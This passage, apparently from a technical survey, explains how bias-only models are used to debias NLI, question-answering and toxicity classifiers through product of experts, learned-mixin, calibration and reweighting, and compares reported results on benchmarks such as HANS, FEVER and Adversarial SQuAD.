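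Puli and colleagues instead specify what carries the meaning, destroy it, and train the bias-only model on what is left. For NLI, they either remove the premise or cut each sentence into runs of a few words and shuffle the runs. For images, they shuffle small patches or blank out the center. If a model still beats chance on the damaged input, it must be using something other than the meaning. The damage has to be selective, since replacing an image with random noise would destroy the bias too.

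One experiment used photos of birds in which 90% of waterbirds appear against water and 90% of landbirds against land, with the proportions reversed in the test set. It debiased the model by reweighting the training examples instead of using a product. Ordinary training reached 68.0% accuracy. Reweighting with bias-only models trained on images with shuffled patches or blanked-out centers raised this to 86.9%, almost the same as the 87.2% reached with labels for the true background.

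### Fit to the test

The gain depends heavily on how closely the bias-only model matches the test. Clark and colleagues built a second TF-IDF model for SQuAD that ignores numbers and pronouns when it matches words, because the distractor sentences in Adversarial SQuAD never repeat a number or pronoun from the question. The table shows F1 scores with both TF-IDF models. The learned-mixin is a product of experts in which a learned weight sets how much the bias-only model contributes to the prediction for each example, and the entropy penalty makes training less likely to set that weight to zero.

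| Training method | Words matched | AddSent | Ordinary SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 42.5 | 80.6 |
| Product of experts | All | 44.4 | 78.2 |
| Product of experts | Filtered | 47.2 | 78.6 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | All | 48.3 | 74.1 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | Filtered | 51.8 | 75.9 |

The filter added about three points with either method and also reduced the loss on ordinary SQuAD, probably because a matching number is often good evidence. If a question mentions 1998, a sentence that mentions 1998 may well contain the answer, whereas a distractor would give some other year. The unfiltered bias-only model uses this evidence, so the main model gets less training signal to use it. However, designing the filter required knowing how the test was made, and Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the entropy penalty on the test set itself, so the 51.8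 is closer to a best case than to what someone facing an unknown test should expect.

HANS gives similar results. Puli and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI using a product of experts with several bias-only models, and averaged four runs of each. Accuracy on HANS was 63.6% with ordinary training, 66.3% when the bias-only model used hand-built overlap features, 66.7% when its input was shuffled in three-word chunks, and 64.5% when the premise was removed from its input. Removing the premise also removes the overlap that HANS tests, which probably explains why this version helped least. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of up to 1.9 points. Puli and colleagues chose the chunk length by trying several on 1,000 HANS examples, so this method also used some information from the test.

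He et al. compared three bias-only models with three main models on the three types of HANS pairs. Training with the bias-only model that used hand-built features gave the highest F1 on non-entailment pairs in eight of the nine cases. On its own, this bias-only model scored zero on those pairs, which means it had learned exactly the rule that HANS breaks. They treat this failure as the sign of a well-chosen bias-only model, though checking for it requires examples on which the bias fails.

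The ninth case, plain word-overlap pairs, is harder to explain. The hypothesis-only model raised BERT's F1 from 7.8 to 79.8, compared with 70.9 for the hand-built features. But a model that never sees the premise cannot measure overlap, so some gains on HANS may come from something other than unlearning overlap.

HANS also tests more than word overlap. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compared it with pairs from MNLI's development set in which over 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. An ordinary BERT scored 12.9% on the non-entailment pairs from HANS but 82.5% on those from MNLI, and the larger RoBERTa model scored 56.2% and 93.6%. The HANS pairs often depend on grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, and no bias-only model can give the main model practice with it.

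### When the bias-only model learns part of the task

The bias-only model should match the bias without capturing real signal, because the main model loses that signal too. Results from He and colleagues on the ordinary SNLI test set show how much accuracy can drop as a result. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Bias-only model | Its own accuracy | BERT | ESIM | Decomposable Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
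| None (ordinary training) | – | 90.8 | 88.0 | 85.3 |
| Hypothesis-only | 61.8 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 83.9 |
| Hand-built features | 76.7 | 86.5 | 79.2 | 75.0 |
| Bag of words | 81.2 | 84.7 | 62.3 | 62.6 |

With the bag-of-words model as the bias-only model, ESIM's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 62.3%, well below the bag-of-words model's own accuracy. If the premise is "A man is sleeping" and the hypothesis is "A man is awake", the words show the contradiction in any order. Suppose the probability of contradiction is 0.95 given the full input, the bag-of-words model also predicts 0.95, and the rest is split evenly between the other two labels in both cases. The ideal main model divides the first distribution by the second and normalizes the result, so it gives all three labels equal probability. At test time, it has to classify such pairs without the bag-of-words model.

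BERT lost much less, probably because it can learn more of what a bag of words misses. Decomposable Attention also ignores word order, so the bag-of-words model leaves it little else to learn. Shuffling carries the same risk, since shuffling a sentence's individual words turns it into a bag of words.

Joshi and colleagues explain why language makes this problem hard to avoid. They distinguish features by two probabilities:

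- The **probability of necessity** applies to examples that have both the feature and the label. It is the probability that the label would change if something else that fits the context replaced the feature.
- The **probability of sufficiency** applies to examples that have neither. It is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label.

In a film review, the director's name has low necessity and low sufficiency for the label, since "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" is positive whoever directed it. A model can safely ignore such a feature. In natural language inference, however, a negation word is often necessary for the label but seldom sufficient. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise about the differential compounding over time, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. Word overlap is similar, because replacing a shared word usually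 breaks an entailment, but many pairs with high overlap are not entailments.

The link between "not" and contradiction in SNLI thus comes partly from the habits of crowd workers, which are specific to the dataset, and partly from what negation does to meaning, which holds in any dataset. A bias-only model trained on negation words learns the combined effect, and dividing by its probabilities removes both parts. If "not" is still somewhat more common in contradictions in other data, the main model will then underestimate the probability of contradiction there. This error does not show up on HANS or the FEVER symmetric set, because they were built so that the cue does not help predict the label.

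Researchers can also easily overestimate how much an ordinary model relies on the bias. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, looked at examples that an ordinary BERT and a bias-only model both classified correctly. They deleted one word at a time from each example, recorded how much each deletion lowered the correct label's score, and compared the two models' results. They set the threshold for counting the results as different by having two people judge 1,000 examples.

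Partial-input bias-only models and BERT relied on clearly different words in about a third of these examples, on both MNLI and FEVER. In one MNLI example, a bias-only model relied mostly on "never", while BERT used the phrase "never worked" together with "worked" in the premise. Such differences were least common where the label was contradiction or "refuted", so BERT did rely on the same cues there. Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that giving all these examples less influence wastes training data. They also note that a model relying on different words may just be relying on a different bias.

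Clark and colleagues had seen the same weakness in their own method. The product of experts only reduces the influence of the examples that the bias-only model gets right. Ideally, they write, the main model would still have to solve those examples without using the bias.

### Toxic-language detection

Bias and meaning are especially hard to separate in toxic language detection. Swear words are a real sign of toxicity, but people also swear among friends or for emphasis, and classifiers often flag those posts too. They also flag harmless posts in African American English more often than other harmless posts. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested whether the learned-mixin could help. They used 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of them labeled toxic, and their main model was RoBERTa.

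One bias-only model counts swear words, and another counts words from a longer list that also includes slurs and names of minority groups. The original plan was to build separate models for slurs and for group names, but these reached only 63% and 67% accuracy, compared with about 63% for always answering "not toxic". Each of these two categories occurs in only about 4% of the training tweets, so even a strong bias in those tweets has little effect on overall accuracy.

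| Measure (%) | Ordinary training | Swear words only | Longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.2 | 89.7 | 90.4 |
| Harmless tweets with swear words flagged as toxic | 64.7 | 43.7 | 44.6 |
| Harmless tweets naming a minority group flagged as toxic | 10.2 | 14.0 | 11.2 |

Errors on harmless swearing fell by about 20 points, but overall accuracy also fell by four to five points. Errors on harmless mentions of minority groups did not improve, even with the list that contains their names. When Zhou and colleagues added the bias-only model back at test time, accuracy returned to about 94%. The main model had therefore trained properly, but it relied on the bias-only model for much of the information in swear words. Some of that information is useful, and a word count cannot separate it from the rest.

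For dialect, the bias-only model received the estimated probabilities that a tweet was in African American English, white-aligned English, Hispanic English or another variety. Debiasing this way hardly helped, as the share of harmless tweets in African American English that the main model flagged fell only from 16.8% to 16.1%. On a separate set of tweets by people who had stated their race, the ordinary model flagged 12.6% of those by African American authors and 7.2% of those by white authors. The debiased model flagged 12.6% and 7.5%.

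Changing the labels worked better. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3 to translate African American English tweets labeled toxic into white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they relabeled the original as harmless, which changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Training on the relabeled data lowered the share of harmless tweets flagged as toxic to 12.7%, and lowered the flagging rates to 10.6% for African American authors and 6.9% for white authors. They present the method as a demonstration and warn against using it in practice, partly because GPT-3's training data probably contained little African American English.

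The comparison suggests that no choice of biased features can correct for wrong labels. A product of experts assumes that the training labels are right and that the only problem is predicting them from the wrong features. If annotators mislabeled harmless tweets because of their dialect, the main model is still trained to reproduce those labels, and it can do so using any dialect cues that the bias-only model missed.

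### Calibration

A bias-only model can use the right features and still give the wrong probabilities. A model is calibrated if, among the examples where it gives a label a probability of 0.9, that label is correct 90% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is secondary for most classifiers, since only the top answer counts, but here the ideal main model divides by the bias-only model's probabilities, so any error in them carries over to the result.

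Suppose labels A and B are equally common. In one example, the real signal alone gives A a probability of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, and the biased features alone give it 0.90, or 9 to 1. If the signal and the biased features are independent given the label, their odds multiply to 36 to 1, a probability of about 0.97. Dividing by the correct bias odds of 9 to 1 recovers the signal's 0.80. If the bias-only model gives A 0.99 instead, or 99 to 1, the division leaves odds of 36 to 99, and the main model gives A a probability of only 0.27.

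The table adds the opposite situation, in which the bias still points to A but the signal gives B a probability of 0.80.

| Bias-only probability of A | Signal favors A: main model's probability of A | Signal favors B: main model's probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (underconfident) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 (correct) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 (overconfident) | 0.27 | 0.98 |

An overconfident bias-only model reverses the main model's answer where the bias was right. An underconfident one leaves some of the bias in, and at 0.65 the main model would wrongly choose A in the last column. All three bias-only models always choose A, so they have the same accuracy, and measuring it would not reveal either problem.

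Xiong and colleagues formalize this in two theorems about the ideal main model, assuming independence and two equally common labels. The first covers a group of inputs to which the bias-only model gives the same probability, say 0.95 for A. The calibration error is the gap between 0.95 and the share of the group whose true label is A. Above a threshold, the larger this error is, the less often the main model gives the answer implied by the real signal alone.

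The threshold depends partly on how much the true effect of the biased features varies within the group, and partly on how clear the signal is in the group's least clear cases. When the signal is clear, a moderate error doesn't change which label is favored. If the signal in the example had given A a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.80, the full odds would be 171 to 1. Dividing by the overconfident 99 to 1 would leave 1.7 to 1, still in favor of A. Xiong and colleagues therefore expect calibration to matter most in tasks like NLI, where people often disagree about the label.

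The second theorem is the one about lost in-distribution accuracy from the previous section. In the example, the bias-only model gives A a probability of 0.99, which is higher than the 0.97 given the full input, so the main model's answer flips. Correcting an overconfident bias-only model can therefore help on both kinds of test data, but correcting an underconfident one may lower in-distribution accuracy.

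Xiong and colleagues found that the bias-only models in common use were poorly calibrated. The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 9.8 percentage points for the overlap model on MNLI, 7.1 for the claim-only model on FEVER and 3.0 for the hypothesis-only model on MNLI. The overlap model was overconfident and the hypothesis-only model underconfident. Overfitting may be one cause of overconfidence, because the bias-only model is usually trained on the same examples for which its predictions are later used to train the main model. Clark and colleagues warn about this but expect it to have little effect on models as simple as theirs.

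The remedy is an extra step between training the two models. Xiong and colleagues tried two standard calibration methods:

- **Temperature scaling** divides all the bias-only model's scores by a single number before the softmax. A number above one makes the model less confident, and the top answer never changes.
- **Dirichlet calibration** replaces each log-probability with a learned weighted sum of all of them. This is more flexible, and it can change the top answer.

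They trained BERT five times with each combination. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy, in percent. The bias-only model is the overlap model for HANS and the claim-only model for version 1 of the FEVER symmetric set.

| Training method | Calibration | HANS | FEVER symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 61.2 ± 3.2 | 56.5 ± 0.9 |
| Product of experts | None | 68.1 ± 3.4 | 62.0 ± 1.3 |
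| Product of experts | Temperature | 69.1 ± 2.8 | 63.3 ± 0.9 |
| Product of experts | Dirichlet | 70.7 ± 1.5 | 65.9 ± 1.1 |
| Learned-mixin | None | 65.5 ± 3.7 | 59.8 ± 2.7 |
| Learned-mixin | Temperature | 63.2 ± 2.7 | 60.0 ± 2.5 |
| Learned-mixin | Dirichlet | 62.7 ± 2.6 | 61.5 ± 2.4 |

Calibration improved the product of experts on both tests. The changes in in-distribution accuracy on MNLI were also consistent with the second theorem. With Dirichlet calibration, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 84.1% with the overconfident overlap model and fell from 83.2% to 82.7% with the underconfident hypothesis-only model.

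But calibration alone does not explain the larger gains, because Dirichlet calibration also made the bias-only models more accurate. It raised the overlap model's accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9% and the claim-only model's from 60.6% to 62.7%. Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, so it tests the effect of calibration more cleanly. It improved results by 1.0 point on HANS, well within the variation between runs, and by 1.3 on FEVER. Calibration probably helps, but by less than the larger gains suggest. It made almost no difference on an MNLI hard set, where the product scored between 79.4% and 79.6% with or without it.

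The learned-mixin got worse on HANS with both methods. Xiong and colleagues point out that their theory does not cover it, because its learned weight changes which bias-only model is best. The weight multiplies the bias-only model's log-probabilities, which is temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each example, so training can undo the calibration.

On images the results were inconsistent. Xiong and colleagues used a nine-class version of the ImageNet photo collection, with a bias-only network that processes only small patches and so tends to learn texture. On ImageNet-A, a set of photos chosen because they fool a standard classifier, the product scored 31.8% without calibration, 31.9% with temperature scaling and 30.5% with Dirichlet calibration. The researchers suggest that people seldom disagree about whether a photo shows a bird, so the signal is clear enough for the method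 to tolerate the calibration error. This explanation would fit the first theorem, but they did not test it separately.

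## Learned-mixin: weighting the bias example by example

A product of experts uses the bias-only model in the same way on every training example. But a bias may hold in some examples and not in others, and the main model may be able to tell which. Clark and colleagues showed that treating all examples alike can make the product over-correct, and they proposed the learned-mixin to fix this.

### A bias that is only sometimes reliable

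Three versions of MNLI each contain an artificial bias. In all three, the hypothesis starts with an added "0", "1" or "2", each standing for one of the three labels. The bias-only model receives only this token. In the out-of-distribution test sets, the token is random.

- **Indicator:** The token matches the correct label 80% of the time.
- **Excluder:** The token matches the correct label only 3% of the time, so it usually rules out one of the three labels.
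- **Dependent:** A second token, at the end of the hypothesis, reveals whether the first is reliable. In 80% of examples the second token is "0", and the first matches the label with 90% probability. In the other 20% the second token is "1", and the first is random.

The table gives accuracy in percent for a recurrent network similar to ESIM. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by one minus the probability the bias-only model gives the correct label. "Unbiased" means training on data with a random first token, which gives an upper bound on accuracy.

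| Training method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent | Dependent, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.36 | 68.06 | 63.23 | 87.90 |
| Reweighting | 75.44 | 70.36 | 69.81 | 85.50 |
| Product of experts | 76.27 | 77.33 | 71.85 | 84.98 |
| Learned-mixin | 76.29 | 77.80 | 75.75 | 77.70 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 76.77 | 77.90 | 75.79 | 76.65 |
| Unbiased | 78.94 | 78.94 | 78.86 | 78.86 |

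On Indicator and Excluder, where the token depends only on the label, the product of experts comes within three points of the upper bound. Reweighting does little on Excluder because the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on almost every example, so the weights are nearly equal.

On Dependent, the product falls seven points short. The first token matches the label in about 79% of all examples, so the bias-only model gives that label a probability of 0.79 and the other two about 0.11 each. Only the main model receives the second token. When the second token is "1", the first is uninformative, and the combined prediction should not favor the first token's label. To prevent this, the main model must cancel the bias-only model's prediction. If the sentences gave no other information, the main model would have to give that label a probability of 0.06 and the other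 two 0.47 each.

At test time the bias model is removed, so the main model has no bias to offset and over-corrects, giving the token's label too little probability. On examples ending in "1", Clark and colleagues found that the main model gave the token's label an average probability of 22.5%, where 33% would be neutral.

The opposite happens when the second token is "0". The first token is then right 90% of the time, more often than the bias-only model predicts, so training pushes the main model to make up the difference by favoring the token's label. The main model therefore still uses the first token, either for or against its label, which would explain why the main model's in-distribution accuracy is six points above that of the unbiased model.

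### The learned weight

The learned-mixin raises the bias-only probabilities to a power that can differ from one example to the next:

*c*(*y*) ∝ *m*(*y*) · *h*(*y*)^*g*(*x*)

This is the same as multiplying the bias-only model's log-probabilities by *g*(*x*) before adding them to the main model's. A weight of 1 gives the plain product, and a weight of 0 gives ordinary training. The weight comes from the main model's last hidden layer, a list of numbers *v*(*x*) that summarizes the example:

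*g*(*x*) = softplus(*u* · *v*(*x*)), where softplus(*z*) = log(1 + *e*^*z*)

Training adjusts the vector *u* together with the rest of the main model. Softplus turns any number into a positive one (−5 becomes 0.007, 0 becomes 0.69, and 5 becomes 5.007), so the weight can come close to zero but cannot go below it. With a negative weight, the combination would divide by the bias-only probabilities instead of multiplying by them, and the main model would have to favor the biased label even more strongly to fit the training data.

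On Dependent, the learned weight averaged 0.00 when the first token was unreliable and 1.91 otherwise, an adjustment the product of experts cannot make. The main model no longer had to cancel the bias, and it gave the token's label an average probability of 34.5%, close to neutral. Out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 71.85% to 75.75%. In-distribution accuracy fell to about the level of the unbiased model, another sign that the main model had stopped using the token.

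The weight behaves similarly on real data. For VQA-CP, the bias-only model predicts the usual answers to each type of question. The weight was higher where these answers were more likely to be right, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on the test data. It was 5.61 for a photo with the question "How many animals?" and the answer 2, which is the most common answer to "how many" questions, and 0.17 for "How many birds?" with the answer 17.

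These examples also suggest a drawback. To give the 17 birds a low weight, the network must already have detected something about the image. Likewise, if it detects that a photo shows two animals, it can lower the loss by giving a high weight to the bias-only model's "2" instead of predicting "2" itself. The weight isn't used at test time, so the main model may have learned to recognize something in the image without learning to use it in its answer.

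### How the weight can fall to zero

The learned weight also creates a way out of debiasing altogether. For any given weight, the loss is lowest when

*m*\*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y* | *x*) / *h*(*y*)^*g*(*x*)

If the weight is zero, the learned-mixin is an ordinary classifier, and the main model learns the bias along with everything else. A flexible enough main model can reach the same loss with a weight of 0, 1 or 2, so how much of the bias it learns depends on which of these solutions training reaches. Xiong and colleagues point out that the learned-mixin therefore lacks the plain product's guarantee of recovering the real signal under the right conditions.

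On Adversarial SQuAD, learned-mixin gave the bias too little weight. With the bias-only model that ignores numbers and pronouns, the weight averaged only 0.13, and the F1 score on AddSent was 42.3, about the same as the 42.5 from ordinary training. On the version of TriviaQA-CP that tests questions about places, the weight averaged 0.25.

### The entropy penalty

To keep the weight from vanishing, Clark and colleagues add a term to the loss. Write *b*(*y*) for the bias-only probabilities after the weight has been applied, that is, *h*(*y*)^*g*(*x*) rescaled to sum to one. The penalty is

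*R* = λ · *H*(*b*), where *H*(*b*) = −Σₖ *b*(*k*) · log *b*(*k*)

*H* is the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. It is highest when the weight is zero, which makes all the probabilities equal, and it approaches zero as the probability concentrates on one label. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training can lower the penalty by raising the weight, which sharpens the bias-only model's contribution.

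The next table shows this for a hypothesis containing "not", for which the bias-only model predicts class probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. In this example, these are also the correct probabilities given the full input, so a debiased main model should give the three classes equal probabilities.

| Weight *g* | Weighted bias-only probability of contradiction | Entropy | Ideal main model's probability of contradiction |
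|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

All three rows give the same combined prediction. With a weight of 0 the main model has the whole bias, and with a weight of 1 it has none. But the entropy keeps falling as the weight rises past 1, and at 2 the main model treats "not" as strong evidence against contradiction. The penalty therefore keeps the weight from falling to 0 but can bring back the over-correction that the learned weight was meant to fix. If the main model could always compensate, even a tiny penalty would push the weight up without limit. In practice, the outcome depends on λ and on how training proceeds.

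With the penalty, the average weight rose from 0.13 to 5.16 on Adversarial SQuAD and from 0.25 to 5.01 on TriviaQA-CP. If the bias-only model rates one sentence three times as likely as another to contain the answer, a weight of 5.16 raises that ratio to about 290. Clark and colleagues attribute the high weights on SQuAD to the weakness of the bias-only model, which can only rank whole sentences, so the combination can often scale it up greatly.

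The penalized model also had the best score on AddSent, but a model that has learned to avoid sentences resembling the question could do well on that test too. A test in which the bias favors wrong answers cannot distinguish a model that ignores the bias from one that reverses it. The random tokens in the Dependent test set are better for this purpose, because following the bias and reversing it both lower accuracy.

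### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The best value of λ varied by a factor of 400 between datasets, so someone with a new dataset could not guess it from these results. It was 0.005 on Excluder and Dependent, 0.01 on Indicator, 0.03 on HANS, 0.2 and 0.4 on the two versions of TriviaQA-CP, 0.36 on VQA-CP and 2.0 on Adversarial SQuAD.

Clark and colleagues chose these values on the test sets, which they describe as an important caveat. They would have preferred to use development sets with a related but different shift, which none of their datasets had. The plain product of experts had no such setting to tune, so their comparison favors the penalized learned-mixin.

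Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) explain in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* why tuning on the test set matters more when the test is out-of-distribution. Such a test is supposed to simulate not knowing what the new data will look like. Settings that suit the training data usually suit test data from the same source, but the best settings may differ greatly when the two sets differ by design, so tuning on the test set can inflate the score much more. Teney and colleagues list the learned-mixin among many VQA-CP methods with this problem.

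Held-out training data are not suitable for choosing λ. The penalty lowered in-distribution accuracy in every case for which Clark and colleagues report it, by between 0.3 and 6.3 points, so choosing λ by in-distribution accuracy would select the weakest penalty available.

*Mind the Trade-off* reports results without tuning λ, using the default for each dataset (0.03 for MNLI). With a hypothesis-only model as the bias-only model, the learned-mixin raised BERT's accuracy on the matched hard set from 76.8% to 79.2%, but in-distribution accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.5%. The plain product did better on both, with 79.8% and 83.5%. With an overlap model and the same λ, the learned-mixin preserved in-distribution accuracy but achieved only about half of the product's gain on HANS. One value of λ may therefore not suit two biases, even in the same dataset. Xiong and colleagues used the same λ with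 a hypothesis-only model and found the learned-mixin slightly ahead of the product on a hard set, 80.0% to 79.4%, but again almost three points behind in-distribution.

In their 2020 paper, Clark and colleagues tuned λ more carefully. They set aside 40,000 of the 200,000 VQA-CP test questions to choose it. For MNLI, they chose it on hard examples from the matched development set and tested on hard examples from the mismatched one. This avoids fitting λ to the test examples, but the development and test data differ from the training data in the same way, so the choice still uses information that would be missing in practice.

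The penalty still reduced in-distribution accuracy, which fell from 84.3% to 76.9% on MNLI, while accuracy on MNLI hard rose from 75.6% to 79.8%. The same paper includes a set of animal photos whose backgrounds often give away the animal. On the photos with the most misleading backgrounds, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 87.7%, but on the full test set it fell from 90.7% to 78.4%. A separate development set makes the out-of-distribution score more trustworthy, but choosing λ by that score alone ignores the accuracy lost on other data.

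### When to use a learned weight

The learned weight is most useful when the bias-only model is crude. In *Look to the Right*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) tested this on SQuAD without an entropy penalty, so they had no λ to tune. They trained BERT only on questions whose answer comes before the nearest word that the passage shares with the question, then tested it on questions whose answer comes directly after such a word.

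One of the bias-only models was a fixed rule that divides the probability equally among the words directly next to a shared word, on one particular side of it, and gives the rest none. With this rule, the product's F1 score was 29.1, far below the 74.1 for ordinary training, whereas the learned-mixin scored 76.8. Because the rule gives most words zero probability, the main model probably got almost no training signal about them. Most of the product's failure came from the rule, since the product scored 78.6 and the learned-mixin 80.0 with the other, more flexible bias-only model, a BERT model that was given only which words of the passage also appear in the question.

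When Shinoda and colleagues trained on all of SQuAD with the flexible model, the learned-mixin lost 0.6 points on questions that share words with the passage, and product of experts lost 3.1. The learned-mixin gained 13 points on questions that share no words with the passage, but there were only 15 such questions, and the researchers call that result unreliable.

Experiments on a related bias support the same conclusion. *Look at the First Sentence* (2020) trained three models on SQuAD questions whose answers all lie in the same sentence of the passage, such as the first, and did this for each of four sentence positions. The learned-mixin beat the product in all twelve combinations of model and position, by about one to 35 points.

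A plain product is the better default when the bias-only model is accurate and the bias is plausibly independent of the rest of the input. Clark and colleagues chose it for this reason in their 2020 paper, for artificial biases in images of digits. A learned weight makes more sense when something else in the input reveals where the bias fails, as in Dependent, or when the bias-only model is too rigid to represent its own uncertainty. Checking the average weight after training is worthwhile and requires no out-of-distribution data. If the weight is close to zero, the method has reverted to ordinary training, and the alternatives are a plain product or a penalty.

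Tuning the penalty fairly takes at least three sets of labeled data besides the training set. The first is a development set with a related but different shift, as Clark and colleagues suggested. For word overlap, this could be MNLI development pairs that share most of their words but are not entailments, mixed with an equal number that are. The second is held-out data from the training distribution, to measure how much accuracy the model loses there. Teney and colleagues recommend evaluating the same trained model on both kinds of data, because retraining it on a more balanced dataset can hide this loss. The third is a final test set, such as HANS, that plays no part in choosing λ. For a fair comparison, the product of experts should be tuned on the same development set, for example by choosing a single exponent for the bias-only probabilities.

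## Results on language tasks, compared with reweighting

A bias-only model can also guide training without multiplying probabilities. Its predictions can set how much each training example counts, or how confident the main model should be about the answer. Most comparisons of these methods with the product of experts and the learned-mixin date from 2019 to 2021 and use BERT or weaker models, which are far smaller than current language models.

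### Three other uses of the same bias-only model

Example reweighting is the simplest alternative, and Clark and colleagues used it as their baseline. For an example whose correct label is *y*, the loss is

loss = −(1 − *h*(*y*)) · log *m*(*y*)

where *h* and *m* are again the probabilities from the bias-only model and the main model. If the bias-only model gives the correct label 0.8, the example counts for a fifth of its usual weight.

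Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raise this weight to a power γ and call the result debiased focal loss:

loss = −(1 − *h*(*y*))^γ · log *m*(*y*)

Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives reweighting. Their default is 2, which discounts biased examples more steeply.

Confidence regularization, from *Mind the Trade-off*, keeps every example at full weight and changes its label instead. An ordinary model, called the teacher, first learns the task and gives each label *k* of a training example a probability *t*(*k*). The method then softens these probabilities according to how well the bias-only model does on the example:

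*s*(*k*) = *t*(*k*)^(1 − *h*(*y*)) / Σⱼ *t*(*j*)^(1 − *h*(*y*))

The main model, a fresh copy of the same network, learns to match the softened probabilities *s* rather than the original label. Suppose the teacher gives the correct label 0.96 and the other two 0.02 each. If the bias-only model gives the correct label 0.1, the softened probabilities are 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03. If it gives 0.8, they are 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24, so the main model still learns the right answer but with less confidence. The method has no setting to tune.

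The table compares these methods on the running example, in which 80 of every 100 training hypotheses with "not" are contradictions, and the bias-only model correctly gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other labels 0.1 each. It shows the probability of contradiction that the main model would learn under each method if "not" were its only input. The teacher's probabilities are the same as above.

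| Training method | Probability of contradiction given "not" |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.80 |
| Reweighting | 0.47 |
| Confidence regularization | 0.42 |
| Product of experts | 0.33 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.16 |

A model that ignores the word "not" should give contradiction a probability of 0.33. Only the product of experts reaches this value, because it divides by the bias-only probabilities, which cancels them. Reweighting and confidence regularization leave some of the bias, while the focal loss overcorrects and makes "not" evidence against contradiction. With two labels instead of three, plain reweighting would cancel the bias exactly.

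No method does best on every test, partly because the tests favor different degrees of correction. A test set such as SNLI hard consists of examples that a biased classifier got wrong, so a method that overcorrects for the bias can score well on it. Leaving some of the bias in improves a method's score on an in-distribution test.

### Word overlap

The table gives accuracy in percent for BERT trained on MNLI with a bias-only model based on word overlap. Scores with a standard deviation are averages of four runs for Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues and five runs for *Mind the Trade-off*. The MNLI scores are for the matched development set, except in the last three rows, which use the matched test set.

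| Source | Training method | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Ordinary | 62.4 | 84.2 |
| | Reweighting | 69.2 | 83.5 |
| | Product of experts | 67.9 | 83.0 |
| | Learned-mixin | 64.0 | 84.3 |
| | Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 66.2 | 84.0 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Ordinary | 61.9 ± 1.9 | 84.5 |
| | Product of experts | 66.3 ± 0.6 | 84.2 |
| | Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 69.3 ± 0.2 | 84.0 |
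| | Debiased focal loss, γ = 3 | 72.0 ± 1.4 | 82.8 |
| *Mind the Trade-off* | Ordinary | 61.1 ± 1.1 | 84.6 |
| | Product of experts | 69.2 ± 2.6 | 83.0 |
| | Confidence regularization | 69.1 ± 1.2 | 84.7 |

Every method beats ordinary training on HANS, and none loses as much as two points on MNLI. The simpler weighting methods do at least as well as the product of experts. The learned-mixin gains least, and the entropy penalty helps only a little. The focal loss result with γ = 3 is a best case, because Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose that value on HANS itself to match how Clark and colleagues had tuned the entropy penalty.

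The ranking also depends on the main model. When Clark and colleagues replaced BERT with a recurrent network, accuracy on HANS rose from 50.6% with ordinary training to 53.7% with the product, 53.4% with the penalized learned-mixin and 52.9% with reweighting. These gains are small, and accuracy on MNLI fell more than it did with BERT, from 78.7% to 76.6%, 74.5% and 77.0% respectively.

### Cues in the hypothesis or the claim

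For biases that lie in one of the two sentences, the bias-only model sees only that sentence. Each cell below gives accuracy on the targeted test, then in-distribution accuracy. All the results come from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues. InferSent is an older recurrent model that encodes the two sentences separately.

| Targeted test and main model | Ordinary | Product of experts | Debiased focal loss |
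|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER symmetric, BERT | 56.5 / 86.0 | 66.3 / 86.5 | 64.0 / 83.1 |
| SNLI hard, BERT | 80.5 / 90.5 | 82.2 / 90.1 | 83.0 / 89.6 |
| SNLI hard, InferSent | 68.9 / 84.2 | 73.7 / 80.4 | 73.1 / 73.5 |
| MNLI mismatched hard, BERT | 77.6 / 84.5 | 79.2 / 84.9 | 78.9 / 84.9 |

With BERT, accuracy rises by one to three points on the hard subsets and barely falls on the ordinary test sets. InferSent's gains and losses are both larger. Focal loss lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI by almost 11 points, to about the same level as on SNLI hard. Product of experts did better on both.

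When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raised the exponent γ for InferSent, accuracy fell steadily on ordinary SNLI but rose on SNLI hard over a wide range of γ values. The exponent therefore works much like the strength of the entropy penalty, and choosing it well requires the same kind of out-of-distribution data.

The largest gain in the table is almost ten points on FEVER, reported by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, but two other studies found smaller gains. *Mind the Trade-off* reports a gain from 57.9% to 61.7% on the same version of the test set, while in-distribution accuracy fell from 85.8% to 83.3%. The calibration study by Xiong and colleagues found a gain of 5.5 points. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues do not report how much their FEVER results varied between runs, so a favorable run may account for part of the difference. They also trained the two models jointly, whereas the other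 two studies trained the bias-only model first.

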